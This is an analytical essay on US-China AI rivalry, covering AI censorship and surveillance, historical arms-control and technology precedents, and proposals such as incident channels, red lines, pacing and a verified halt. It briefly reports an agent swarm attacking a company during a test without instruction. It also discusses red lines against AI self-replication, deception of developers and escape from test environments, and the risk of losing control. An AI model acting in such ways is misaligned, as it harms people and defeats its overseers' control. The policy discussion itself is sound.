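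An adapted model may also reflect the importer's values. Models that Indian companies built on DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen refused to discuss abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen. Cheap open models helped these organisations produce their own censorship, which is different from adopting China's. These cases also weaken Drexel's model of encoded values.

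Someone who dislikes the politics of a closed American model can only give it different instructions or switch to another company's model.

### Surveillance in China and abroad

AI can also strengthen a government without changing anyone's opinions. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government purchases. Local authorities bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

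It is hard to tell whether police purchases of facial recognition reduce protest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make surveillance appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather outdoors and which local officials can't control. They found that weather that usually favours protest led to less protest in areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in other areas.

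This is good but indirect evidence that the technology suppresses protest. Areas that bought cameras may have strengthened their police in other ways at the same time. The counts of unrest come from news reports, which could miss protests where surveillance made reporting dangerous. Fewer protests over a few years also don't show that the technology could make a regime impossible to remove.

The contracts also helped the companies, which produced about 49 per cent more software in the two years after winning one, some of it for commercial customers. Repression and innovation therefore supported each other, contrary to the hope that an autocracy would have to relax political control to stay at the technological frontier.

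In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy Chinese surveillance AI, particularly in years of unrest. The economists found no such pattern in American AI exports, or in Chinese exports of other advanced technologies.

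Purchases of Chinese surveillance technology tended to coincide with a decline in the buyer's political institutions. But a president who is consolidating power may well buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year, so the cameras need not have caused the decline. The study also counts only deals, which is little evidence of how the police used the equipment. Its findings are much stronger evidence about who wants the technology than about whether it turns democracies into autocracies.

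### American state use

American police also use facial recognition, but researchers have mostly studied its effects on crime and racial disparities rather than on protest. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (2022), found a wider gap between Black and white arrest rates in cities whose police used it. Their comparison has a similar weakness to the Chinese one, because cities that buy the technology differ from those that don't.

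Oversight has often lagged behind use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) that federal law enforcement agencies had run about 60,000 facial recognition searches before requiring any training for the staff involved.

Some American uses of AI are openly political. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. That September a federal judge ruled that the administration's wider policy of deporting foreign students and academics over pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. These events show that an American government may want to use AI against critics and that a court can rule against it. But the ruling came months after the first arrests, and an AI system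 could review millions of accounts in that time.

Companies can also refuse some government uses of their models, though refusing can have consequences. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Lawful purposes can include a good deal of surveillance, because American agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant. AI could combine such records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

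In September 2025 an Associated Press investigation found that IBM and other American companies had also sold technology to Chinese police for years, and that some of it helped to build the surveillance system in Xinjiang. The export study's finding that American AI does not go disproportionately to autocracies is evidence in America's favour, but a few sales to the wrong police force can still do great damage.

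The American and Chinese records differ most in what can happen after an abuse. The American cases above are public because auditors, reporters, judges and a company objected. China has few equivalents, so outsiders have to infer what its police do from indirect evidence such as purchase records and weather data.

### What today's models can tell us about later ones

A chatbot's censorship is evidence of what a government now demands of public products, but not of what anyone would train a superintelligence to value. China's rules apply to services for the public, so a system that designed chips inside a laboratory would not have to pass the tests that made DeepSeek evasive about Taiwan. Its developers would have to choose its goals without guidance from any current regulation.

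A model can also refuse requests without having a goal. The models in Liu and colleagues' study could distinguish criticism from mobilisation and refused both, but they may only have been following a rule. A system that acted on its own for months would need something more like goals, and developers might fail to give it the ones they intended. In that case, neither country's values would shape what it did.

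The findings on training data may apply better to future systems. State media influenced American models, including the more capable ones, although no American developer wanted it to. If later systems still learn from the open web, they could absorb similar assumptions where nobody thinks to look. But developers who know about the problem can test for it and change the mix of training text.

The surveillance studies are more relevant to the long run, because a ruler can use AI to watch a crowd even if it doesn't share his values. They support one part of the argument about lock-in, that AI can make dissent easier to suppress. They don't test whether AI can replace soldiers and officials, because people still had to watch the screens and make the arrests.

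Judging by today's models, political values in AI also seem easy to change from one version to the next. DeepSeek's models became much more evasive within weeks. A government that controlled a far more powerful system could presumably make it more liberal or more restrictive just as quickly, as long as the system still accepted retraining.

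## Historical evidence on technological leads and arms control

Countries have led in powerful technologies before, and rivals have signed agreements to limit some of them. That history helps test whether a technological lead turns into lasting dominance and whether rivals can agree to restrain a technology that might decide a war. The cases are few and all differ from AI, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of how likely it is.

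### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The historian Michael Gordin told the Carnegie Council (2010) that the time between these tests was the only period in which just one country could explode nuclear bombs. That monopoly lasted a little over four years, while the American lead in AI today is three to nine months.

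The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States less influence over the Soviet Union than one might expect. While it lasted, Stalin gave up nothing he already held, tightened his control of Eastern Europe, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. American bombs did reassure Western Europe, and they may have made Stalin more careful, since his forces did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied Berlin.

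One reason was that the United States had very few bombs. Military planners thought they would need about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes how grim Truman looked when he learned in 1947 how small the stockpile was. The armed forces also had too few trained teams to assemble the bombs. The planners also expected the Red Army to overrun most of Western Europe, either in response to an atomic attack or in starting a war itself. Bertrand Russell was among those who wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, but Truman never made such a threat.

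American officials also thought they had more time than they did. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how the question of when other countries would get the bomb had a crucial influence on policy. In July 1949, American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one eight weeks after that estimate.

Spies helped shorten the US nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors itself, which was most of the work.

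The United States stayed far ahead after 1949. It had about 200 warheads that year, according to American Scientist, and over 30,000 by the mid-1960s. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 it had roughly eight times as many as the Soviet Union, but Kennedy still considered a nuclear war unacceptable. A six-month lead in AI would also produce an eightfold gap in capability if capability doubled every two months. Warheads and AI capability are different, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that such a gap would be decisive.

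The monopoly also encouraged the Soviet Union to race. *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes the Soviet effort as small before August 1945. The same chapter notes that fear of a German bomb drove the British and American projects, although Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a serious attempt. The American project continued after US intelligence learned this in late 1944. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for that reason. Someone who believes that Beijing has not ordered a race to superintelligence could reasonably worry that Washington will repeat this mistake.

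A leader in AI might be able to use its advantage much faster than Truman could. Reactors produced plutonium slowly, but a company that has trained a model can run thousands of copies within hours on chips it already owns. Theft would also be more valuable. The Soviet Union had to build an industry to use the design Fuchs handed over, while someone who steals a model's parameters has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Private companies also own the best AI, whereas Truman's government owned every American bomb.

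### Industrial revolutions

Atomic bombs have almost no civilian use, so steam power and electricity may be better guides to AI. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning they have uses in most industries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that how much a country gains from such technologies depends more on how quickly they spread through its whole economy than on whether it dominates a few new industries. The usual explanation is that countries rise by dominating industries such as textiles, chemicals or electronics and profiting from being first.

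*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's historical evidence. Britain gained most from the first industrial revolution because it had many mechanics and engineers, some trained at evening lectures, who could put machines to work in ordinary firms. German chemists later made more celebrated discoveries than American ones, but the United States pulled ahead as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and its economy grew to 71 per cent of the size of the American economy but never caught up. Ding attributes this to the wider use of computers in the United States.

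Ding thinks the most important factor is education that produces large numbers of competent engineers, not just a few brilliant ones. On that basis, he expects the United States to benefit more from AI than China will.

One of the reviewers, David Kang, has a simpler explanation for why Japan did not overtake the United States. Japan had so many fewer people that each would have had to produce two or three times as much as an American for the economies to be equal. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's economy, at about 65 per cent of America's, still has further to go than Japan's did at its peak. His reply shows that Japan was a serious challenger, but it doesn't answer Kang's objection because it doesn't show that computers, rather than population,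 stopped Japan.

Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory is hard to use, because people can identify a general-purpose technology only in retrospect and its effects take decades to arrive. Ding answers that patent records can give early clues, and that governments can at least learn from history what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

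Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the most important question for AI, which is whether it might be unique because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. An AI agent might be able to reorganise a company's software, whereas electricity could not rewire a factory by itself. If AI could do the work of the engineers in Ding's theory, a country short of engineers could buy more chips instead. Ding's reply doesn't address this possibility.

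Britain is the best historical example for people who expect a technological lead to matter for centuries. The United States overtook Britain's economy within about a hundred years of the industrial revolution, but by then Britain had used its wealth and weapons to build an empire whose influence has lasted. Indian courts, for example, still use English. However, Britain kept its industrial lead for several decades, and it conquered countries that could not destroy London.

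### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give up its bombs once international controls were in place. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that ordinary inspections could not stop countries from building bombs. *The failed plan to centralize the nukes* describes the committee's alternative, an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. Any mine outside the authority's control would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what a mine was for.

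Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN on 14 June 1946. He told delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Baruch added penalties for violators that no Security Council member could veto.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then set up controls. The Soviet Union would keep its veto.

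Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without any way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building some. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was useless without them. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, negotiations continued until the Soviet test of 1949.

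Probably neither government expected the talks to succeed. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

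AI chips could be a point of control, as uranium was in Baruch's plan, because a few suppliers control their production and large data centres are hard to hide. But an authority that took over the chips would take them from some of the world's richest companies, whereas governments already controlled most work on atomic energy in 1946.

The danger of losing control also gives the leader in AI a reason Truman lacked to accept limits. But everyone in 1946 knew what had happened to Hiroshima. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments have to decide what to do about them.

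### The Moscow-Washington hotline

The hotline agreement, which followed the Cuban missile crisis, was much more modest. During the crisis, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, which opened that August. It carried text because officials thought leaders would be more likely to misunderstand each other in conversation.

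The hotline agreement did not limit any weapons, and the two sides only had to verify that the line worked, which operators tested every hour. The hotline has outlasted the Soviet Union. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviets that American aircraft near the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship, not to join the war.

Johnson could send that message because he knew what his aircraft were doing. If a company lost control of an AI agent, its engineers might know hours or days before the president did. A channel for AI incidents, such as the one Washington and Beijing announced in 2026, therefore depends on companies quickly telling their own governments what has happened.

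### Nuclear treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States, Russia and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they may receive help with civilian nuclear power, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

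IAEA inspectors compare a country's records with what they find, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and designs its inspections to detect the loss of that much.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has held fairly well. Kennedy feared in 1963 that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are now nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq hid a weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, partly because inspectors mostly visited the sites Iraq had declared. American protection also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons by giving countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build them.

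The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of this treaty together while aiming missiles at each other. They could do so because it did not require either of them to give up any weapons. The treaty is therefore good evidence that rivals can cooperate to keep a technology from others, but weak evidence that they will restrain themselves.

Inspectors would find AI harder to measure than plutonium. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same AI capability with less compute, so a compute limit that was strict in one year could be far too loose three years later. Inspectors also cannot seal an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

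Washington and Moscow later limited their own arsenals as well:

| Agreement | Main limit | Checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other remote surveillance | Both countries added warheads to their missiles |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defence sites each, later one | The same | The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that one of its radars broke the treaty; the United States withdrew in 2002 |
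| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules | Satellites, exchanges of data and visits to bases | Both countries made the cuts; the treaty expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | The same, with up to 18 inspections a year | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty expired in February 2026 |

The early US-Soviet nuclear treaties limited launchers because satellites could count silos but could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. So both countries put more warheads on each missile. An AI treaty could have the same weakness. Satellites can detect a large data centre but can't show what its chips are calculating, and a limit on the number of data centres would encourage each country to get more computing out of the ones it had.

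*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that SALT did little to reduce arsenals but prepared the way for later cuts. This is plausible, although the cuts under START I came at the end of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union had other reasons to disarm. When they signed SALT I in 1972, each could already destroy the other, so neither was giving up a realistic chance of victory.

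The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty comes closest to a ban on a decisive technology, because an effective missile defence could have let one side attack without fear of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, accepted it for 30 years. But they doubted that such defences would work, and governments that expected superintelligence soon would not have that reason for restraint. China was not a party to any of the treaties in the table, so it and the United States would start with much less shared experience of inspections.

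### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how hard it can be to enforce a ban without inspections. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

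The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make civilian medicines and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

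American officials had not worried much about verification, because President Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969 and did not think the United States needed them. Some Soviet scientists believed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the United States had no good way to convince them otherwise.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent for AI in two ways. First, the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, much as the same chips can train a medical model or one that plans cyberattacks. Second, private ownership makes inspection harder. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, partly to protect its drug companies' secrets, and AI companies would have similar objections to foreign inspectors. But frontier AI training should be harder to hide than the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat,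 which could use ordinary-looking buildings, because it currently takes a very large and power-hungry data centre.

The other is that a danger did not produce restraint even though it would also threaten the winner. Sverdlovsk showed that germs can infect the people who make them, but the programme continued for over a decade afterwards. Soviet leaders probably thought they could contain the risk. A government that thought the same about superintelligence might also cheat, even if it sincerely feared losing control.

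### Intelsat

Intelsat, an organisation that owned communications satellites, shows how a leading country can share control without giving it up. In the early 1960s, the United States was far ahead in these satellites and could have built a worldwide system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose to work with partners mainly because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in poorer countries. After negotiations, it signed interim agreements with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia in August 1964.

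Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gives the United States 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Countries that joined later could have no more than 17 per cent between them, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below 0.83 × 61, or about 50.6 per cent.

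Important decisions needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so the Europeans could block a decision if they stayed united. For some urgent matters, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days, so the Americans could then overrule the Europeans if the other three agreed. The main check on members' spending was the requirement to open their project accounts to the governing committee.

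The arrangement worked, and Intelsat's satellites covered the world by 1969. The United States had promised to renegotiate, and new agreements in 1973 capped its vote at 40 per cent. Competition from other satellites and cables later weakened the organisation. Its members privatised it in 2001, and the satellite company SES bought the resulting business in July 2025, according to ITSO (2025), which still oversees its public obligations.

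The Soviet Union never joined. American officials approached Moscow several times in 1963, but the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for talks in February 1964, said that Soviet reluctance should not delay the system. Moscow agreed to discuss it that month. In a memorandum included in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, the department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, then recommended waiting until June, when the talks with Europe would be far enough along that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal".

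Intelsat's terms were also unattractive to the Soviet Union. The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972) calculates that it would have had 0.5 per cent of the votes. Moscow also objected that only members of the International Telecommunication Union could join, which shut out the People's Republic of China, among others. Moscow set up a rival, Intersputnik, which gave every country one vote but depended on Soviet rockets. In 1972 Intersputnik had nine members and Intelsat had 83. Even so, the two superpowers agreed to run an improved hotline through both American-backed and Soviet satellites. They drafted the agreement so that Moscow would not have to deal formally with Intelsat.

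Forethought suggests Intelsat as a model for an AGI project, but acknowledges that AGI would matter more to armed forces than communications satellites did, and that private companies have so far led its development. It adds that the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make AI chips, while it needed no ally's technology to build satellites. American allies could therefore ask for better terms than they got in 1964. Sharing would also be riskier, because a member of an AGI project might copy the finished model. Intelsat members had free access to inventions made under its contracts, but still needed rockets to launch a satellite of their own.

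China would probably be outside an AI project on Intelsat's terms, as the Soviet Union was outside Intelsat. But the Soviet Union made few international telephone calls and had little need for a worldwide satellite network, whereas China already builds and exports its own AI models.

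## Proposed forms of international cooperation

The Baruch Plan failed because each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and any agreement on AI has to deal with the same problem. Some proposals made between 2023 and 2026 ask so little of the US and China that neither would risk much. Others leave China out or rely on inspectors, and the most ambitious would have many countries build AGI together.

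### Shared terms and incident reports

In September 2026, soon after the Washington summit, Liu Chong proposed that the US and China start by agreeing on a common language for AI risk. Liu works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing institute with links to the Ministry of State Security. According to Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자' 美에 제안* ("China proposes a common language of AI risk to the US"), his examples are how much independence makes an AI system dangerous, which kinds of behaviour count as a security incident, and when a growing risk should make a developer slow down or stop training. Neither country would have to change its industrial policy or share its technology.

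This arrangement would have two members and no staff. Each government would keep all its powers, and they would share only information. Reporting incidents would require slightly more structure. Paul Triolo explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to decide which incidents are serious enough to tell each other about, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in either country.

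Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, drafted a fuller proposal with the help of OpenAI's Astra model. His *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* calls for quarterly meetings, preferably in Switzerland, led by the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier. Working groups would continue between meetings. The agenda would cover dangers that neither country can handle alone, from accidental nuclear escalation to financial instability.

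Both governments could join without giving up much. Washington would keep its advantage, and Beijing would learn something about American models that it can't download. But Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, which officials in Washington may see as a request for intelligence, and Beijing would have to admit to its own accidents.

Every stricter design needs a glossary of agreed definitions, because two countries can't ban "dangerous autonomy" before they agree on what it is. A quick message could also stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. Critics can fairly say that a glossary does not prevent anyone from building anything. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship can bear.

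### Joint research and common red lines

The next step would be to work together on safety. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that American and Chinese experts develop common methods for making AI agents do what people want and for keeping them inside safe environments. They note that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuses requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models do. Americans would be safer if its developers fixed this. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the two governments write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability, with help from national AI institutes in other countries.

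Red lines are things that no AI system should do or be able to do. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed five: AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its developers. Chinese guidance now addresses some of the same risks. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* reports that a national technical committee has named self-improvement, deception of evaluators and escape from test environments as risks, though developers have no legal duty to follow its advice.

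In most versions, each government would decide whether its own companies had crossed a line. This is a weakness because developers measure danger differently. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. Liu doubts that fixed lines are practical while the technology changes so fast, and prefers responses that scale with the risk. He is right that fixed lines can go out of date, but a company eager to release a model can dispute a sliding scale more easily.

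Washington might refuse to cooperate on safety research because it can also improve products. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful to militaries as well as hospitals. Beijing might refuse if Washington is cutting off its chips while offering to help with safety. The two could avoid much of this by choosing subjects that do little for capability, such as how to seal a test environment. The harder problem is that a promise to respect a red line won't restrain a country that expects the other to cross it. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) therefore argues for shared warning signs with enforceable brakes, which would not require trust.

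### Slowing down together

By IFP's count, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed two months later. It uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep developing models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

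Two things persuaded Amodei. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two spent on safety research, he thinks, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

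1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

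The third step has four levels, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* The level below a pause is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei doesn't expect to reach a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes American legislation that would include the speed limit.

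Each country would keep whatever its own AI earned. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as wanting the democracies' lead to stay "as large as possible". He asks Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop smuggling, distillation and the renting of chips abroad. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that the state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to shut China out of global AI governance. Trump rejected the slowdown for the opposite reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

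Amodei is asking China to cooperate with a plan that aims to keep it behind in AI. The best defence of this approach is that a close race leaves no room for caution, an argument he made in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk.

The worked game based on Roussel and colleagues' model supports this defence only in part, because chip controls make Chinese racing less dangerous but not less likely. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, the laggard will pause only if C, the harm it would suffer from a catastrophe, is above about 4.3. If chip controls raised the leader's chance to 99 per cent, the threshold would rise to about 4.9, so the controls would give Beijing no reason to slow down. But a laggard that raced against a careful leader would then win about 8 per cent of the time instead of 50.

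American companies might slow down without waiting for Beijing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies closely. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American compute would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. This is encouraging for short delays, but Amodei wants a year or two, which is longer than the entire estimated lead. The effect of a slowdown that long would depend heavily on how much of China's progress comes from following American companies.

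### A coalition of democracies

Democracies could also set terms among themselves and invite others to accept them, as Amodei proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would stay ahead in AI, guard the chip supply chain and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually it would offer access even to hostile governments if they stopped competing with it. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, sees the offer as a reward for not attacking democracies, after which AI would help people in autocracies get past their censors and press for reform.

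The United States would dominate such a coalition. According to The Korea Times, it has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and the European Union has about 5 per cent, so the United States would hold about 94 per cent of their combined total. The allies' bargaining power would come mainly from the chip supply chain, especially Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. Washington would give up little by joining, although the alliance it is actually building does not require members to be democracies. Beijing would almost certainly refuse, because the Communist Party is unlikely to accept better medicine from people who expect the same technology to end its rule.

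The main objection to the coalition is that it excludes China, the country whose cooperation it most needs. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, from the Toda Peace Institute, argues that governance of such large risks must extend beyond the coalition's members. It proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verification, that the states most exposed to biological and cyber risk have a central part in setting standards, and that a body with wider membership restrict the most dangerous systems. Supporters of the coalition can reply that a few allies could agree on rules this year, while the UN might take a decade, and that other countries could join later. But those countries are more likely to join if they have had some say in the rules.

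Tegmark objects that the winner could not control its AI, and he likens AI companies' assurances to those of tobacco and asbestos firms. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, and how China would react to an overwhelming advantage.

### A verified halt

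*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a draft treaty for people who think slowing AI development isn't enough. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous work until it could go ahead safely, and people could keep using today's safe systems.

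The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have taken. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to register it. The coalition's technical staff would carry out the checks. The draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If they cut it to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take only 10²⁴ in a little over four years. But inspectors would find such research much harder to detect than chips.

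A government would sign an agreement to pause AI development if it feared losing control of AI more than it wanted to win the race. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, thinks China has the stronger incentive to sign because it is behind. But China would have to admit foreign inspectors, and it would still have fewer chips than the United States when the pause ended. Washington would be giving up a lead that Trump has promised to keep.

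The political obstacles are large. Jeremie Harris, a founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a direct deal between presidents after an AI accident kills many people. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, on the commentary site The Dossier, argues that a deal would slow down only the US, because nobody could check on China, and compares it with the Paris climate agreement. Alexander's answer is for the two countries to prepare now by building the monitoring and agreeing on a red line that would start a pause and the safety measures that would end it.

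Anthropic's position shows that support for a pause can be highly conditional. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company favoured one only if well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, doubted that the call was genuine. Five months later Amodei called a pause undesirable.

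Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed a deal between the United States and China that would not halt AI development. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the terms. AI research would be visible to outsiders, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. Companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability, so that no project built an overwhelming lead. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the compute they had added since signing it. To ensure that this compute could be destroyed without a war, each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the Americans could build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada.

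### A joint project to build AGI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, goes further than any of these plans. One consortium would have the sole right to build advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. Work on narrow AI, which does specific tasks, could continue freely. The consortium would work in highly secure facilities and share the benefits fairly among the signatories. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how governments would come to accept the ban.

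China would gain a share in a technology in which it is behind, but would have to open its own work to foreigners. The United States would have to take frontier research away from some of its most valuable companies. MAGIC would also have no competitor to expose its mistakes. Its supporters can reply that an organisation without rivals has no reason to hurry, and that several suspicious governments would be watching it.

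Forethought's proposed project, modelled on Intelsat, is easier for Washington to accept because the United States would keep its majority. Allies that invested would receive votes, profits and access, more than a purely American project would give them. China would probably be left out and might see the project as its rivals' joint bid for dominance. The design could therefore reduce competition among democracies while giving Beijing a stronger reason to race or to sabotage the project.

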